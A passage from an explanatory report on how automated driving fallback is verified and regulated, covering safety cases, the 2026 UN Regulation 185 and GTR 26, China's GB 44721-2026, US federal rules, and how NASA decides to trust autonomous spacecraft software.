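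A model checker covers only what engineers put into the model. In the six-state example, its result would depend on the assumption that the confirm buttons work. Fault injection tests such assumptions by breaking parts on purpose. If a tester jams the buttons in the pressed position, the software may register a confirmation as soon as it issues a transition demand, and the car again has no driver. The designers could fix this by making the software accept only a press that begins after the demand.

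Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of speed, bend, traffic and reaction time, but its results depend on assumptions about how drivers behave. Only trials with people can show whether drivers press the buttons out of habit, without looking up. These trials are usually small, which limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If all 30 volunteers in a trial take over safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

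In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how much testing of the fallback response is enough under the UN rules. It encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and how many, but the revised version no longer mentions numbers of users or statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This gives manufacturers flexibility but makes it easier to present a small trial as adequate.

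### From checks to a safety case

None of these checks establishes that a car is safe, so a safety case argues why the evidence from them supports a claim about a particular system. Narrower claims support a main claim, such as that release 5 of a Level 3 feature transfers control with acceptable risk on dry motorways at up to 100 kilometres per hour.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Changes that reopen it |
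|---|---|---|
| The software never switches off before the driver confirms | Model checking, fault injection | New mode logic, or new sensors that feed it |
| Drivers can take over in the time they have | Trials with people | Higher speed, a new alert, a different group of drivers |
| The steering does not jump | Simulation, track tests | Sharper bends, a new steering system |
| The car can stop with acceptable risk if nobody responds | Simulation, track tests | Roads without a shoulder, wet or icy roads |

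If the manufacturer widens the operational design domain, the argument usually keeps its structure but needs new evidence. Adding rain, for instance, means the claim about stopping needs new evidence because the car takes more distance to brake. Changing the level of automation changes the structure of the argument. At Level 4, no driver has to take over, so the argument no longer depends on the trials with drivers. The claim about stopping then has to cover every failure that a driver would previously have handled.

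A software update is harder to judge because its effects may be indirect. With Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, an engineer who reopened only the claims that mentioned prediction might have missed the effect on school buses.

### Do developers argue themselves into believing a system is safe?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather they search for ways it could cause harm.

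In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, given its long record.

Independent review of the case helps, as defenders of the method usually reply, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser too. A reviewer needs the expertise and data to challenge the developer, and should not depend on the developer for future work. Having the reviewer try to build a case that the system is unsafe may also help.

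The other reply is that operation will expose a false claim. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for early signs that a car, perhaps after an update, responds differently from the system that passed its assessment. Monitoring is most convincing when the developer has stated beforehand what would count against the claim. For example, a manufacturer might claim that drivers fail to respond to fewer than 1 in 10,000 transition demands. If its fleet issues 50,000 demands in a year, the claim allows for about five failures. Fifteen would be strong evidence against the claim, because if it were true, that many would occur by chance in fewer than one year in a thousand.

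Regulators would prefer to detect danger before a crash happens. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both signals are useful, but the recordings are of human drivers, and automated cars may have different warning signs. Neither measure would detect a car that illegally passes a school bus while keeping a safe distance from everyone.

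### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Under it, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before sale, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may write into its own law.

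The two texts share their technical foundation. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) says that both rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. *A Global Legal Framework for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Mičák and Lukashenko, 2026) explains that regulators accept that no single test method can demonstrate safety, so they combine simulation, track tests, road tests and audits.

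The UN rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over (roughly Level 3) from those that don't (roughly Level 4). With the first kind, the car must check that the person is ready before it transfers control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

**Fallback.** If the person does not respond, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, which the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition". The rules state when a car must do this, but not how to do it or where to stop. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and lists the lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking spot as possible places to stop.

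**Safety management.** UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. The management system sets out who in the company is responsible for safety and how the company handles risks.

The manufacturer's safety case must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance lets each manufacturer explain how it defines such a driver, without favoring any approach. Two carmakers could therefore meet the same requirement with benchmarks that are hard to compare.

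**Monitoring.** Manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles in service and report significant safety events. Each vehicle also stores data about its automated driving. An amendment proposed in May 2026 specified images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Those images would show most of a takeover, but not all of a 10-second transition demand.

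According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out in April that a manufacturer must report a car's failure to reach a minimal risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way there. A car that stopped in front of a fire engine might therefore count as a successful fallback. The working group has agreed to look further at stopping places that contribute to a collision. Britain has also suggested considering new requirements for what a car does when it expects remote support and gets none, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

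Neither text yet binds a carmaker by itself. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. Connected Automated Driving had expected entry into force about a month after the June vote. The regulation will not apply in countries that object or that choose not to begin applying it on that date. The June vote was enough to establish the global technical regulation, but that regulation has no effect on the road until a country adopts it.

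The rules will probably change soon. Regulators expect to adopt the guidance in March 2027. A new working group first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries, but not automated parking. It closely resembles the UN rules. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the standard builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

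A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is able to take over and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond, as China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) explains. It must also show clearly when automated driving is ready, active or disengaged, which addresses the second way a car can end up with nobody driving.

China relies more on outside testing. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) describes three checks: a review of the manufacturer's ability to manage safety, a review of its safety file for the product, and confirmation tests that a third-party body runs on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The tests should make it harder for a manufacturer to hide a poor system behind a persuasive safety file, although it can also tune a car to pass tests it knows in advance.

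| | UN Regulation 185 | China's GB 44721-2026 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Open to objections until about 30 January 2027 | Published; applies from 1 July 2027 | No specific safety rule for automated driving |
| Safety benchmark | Competent and careful driver | Qualified and attentive driver | None |
| Check before sale | Approval authority reviews the safety case | Review of the safety file and third-party tests | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |

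The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. States such as California add their own conditions. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating a new global regulation, in whole or in part, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

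For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, the design of controls and displays, and behaviour after a crash. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027, so American companies will probably operate for at least another year without a federal requirement to show anyone a safety case. They can therefore improve their systems without waiting for approval, but much of the federal checking happens only after something has gone wrong.

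### How space agencies decide to trust software

NASA classifies its software by what depends on it, and software for crewed spacecraft is in the strictest class. Software assurance staff check that each project does the work required for its software's class, from writing requirements to testing. For its most critical missions, NASA adds independent verification and validation, in which staff at a separate facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, analyse the software. The facility has its own managers and budget, so the managers of a project that is behind schedule cannot easily pressure the reviewers.

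Road vehicles and aircraft also earn trust through use, which is harder in space. Freed considers long use by many different users perhaps the best source of trust in complex software, but mission software is often custom-built, so its first real use is the mission. Managers have therefore often refused to fly advanced autonomy. Even Remote Agent, which NASA originally meant to control Deep Space 1 for the entire mission, got only partial control for two weeks when little was at stake.

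Autonomous software also depends on models of the spacecraft that describe, for example, which valve feeds which thruster. Freed warns that the software is only as reliable as these models. The specialists who know the hardware have to help write and check the models, because a programmer might not notice that one lists the wrong valve.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging autonomy before flight by rating trust separately from technical readiness. Space agencies already rate a technology's maturity on a scale from 1 to 9, but the paper argues that this is not enough for software that makes decisions. Engineers cannot measure judgement the way they measure a battery's mass and power, and they cannot fully reproduce the conditions of space on Earth.

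They distinguish trust, which is what people feel about a system, from trustworthiness, which is the system's real competence given its authority and the consequences of its actions. The same software could therefore be trustworthy enough to choose which rocks a rover photographs but not to land it. Operators may trust a system too much and use it where it doesn't work, or trust it too little and switch it off when it is useful. One pilot in a study they cite expected pilots to turn the automation off after a single mistake.

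A separate trust rating is useful if it shows whether operators understand the system's limits, but misleading if a high rating means only that they like the system.

### What a mission authority can accept

A mission authority can decide how much risk of failure its project should carry. It typically rates each risk by probability and severity. Under the American military's rating scheme, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, a catastrophic outcome counts as a serious risk even when its probability is remote, while a negligible outcome never rates above medium. Two missions can use the same software but accept different levels of risk. Operators who accept less risk can demand more verification or choose a mode with larger safety margins.

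The accepted risk in spaceflight can be high by the standards of road traffic. For commercial flights to the International Space Station, NASA limited the estimated chance of losing the crew to 1 in 270. Astronauts know the danger and agree to it. If Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides carried the same risk, about 1,500 rides a week would end in death.

A mission authority can also accept a known fault if its operators can work around it. Perseverance's team dealt with some faults in the scheduling software by giving its trained staff a new rule. A road regulator cannot depend on such rules, because some of the millions of drivers will not read or remember them. George McGee, for example, used Autopilot on a type of road that Tesla's manual ruled out.

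People are free to accept risk only for themselves. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a test of someone's car, so a regulator has to protect them no matter how much risk the buyer will accept. Space authorities face the same problem in crowded orbits. Hobbs and colleagues warn that one collision there could set off others and create a large amount of debris, which would endanger satellites whose owners had no say in accepting the risk.
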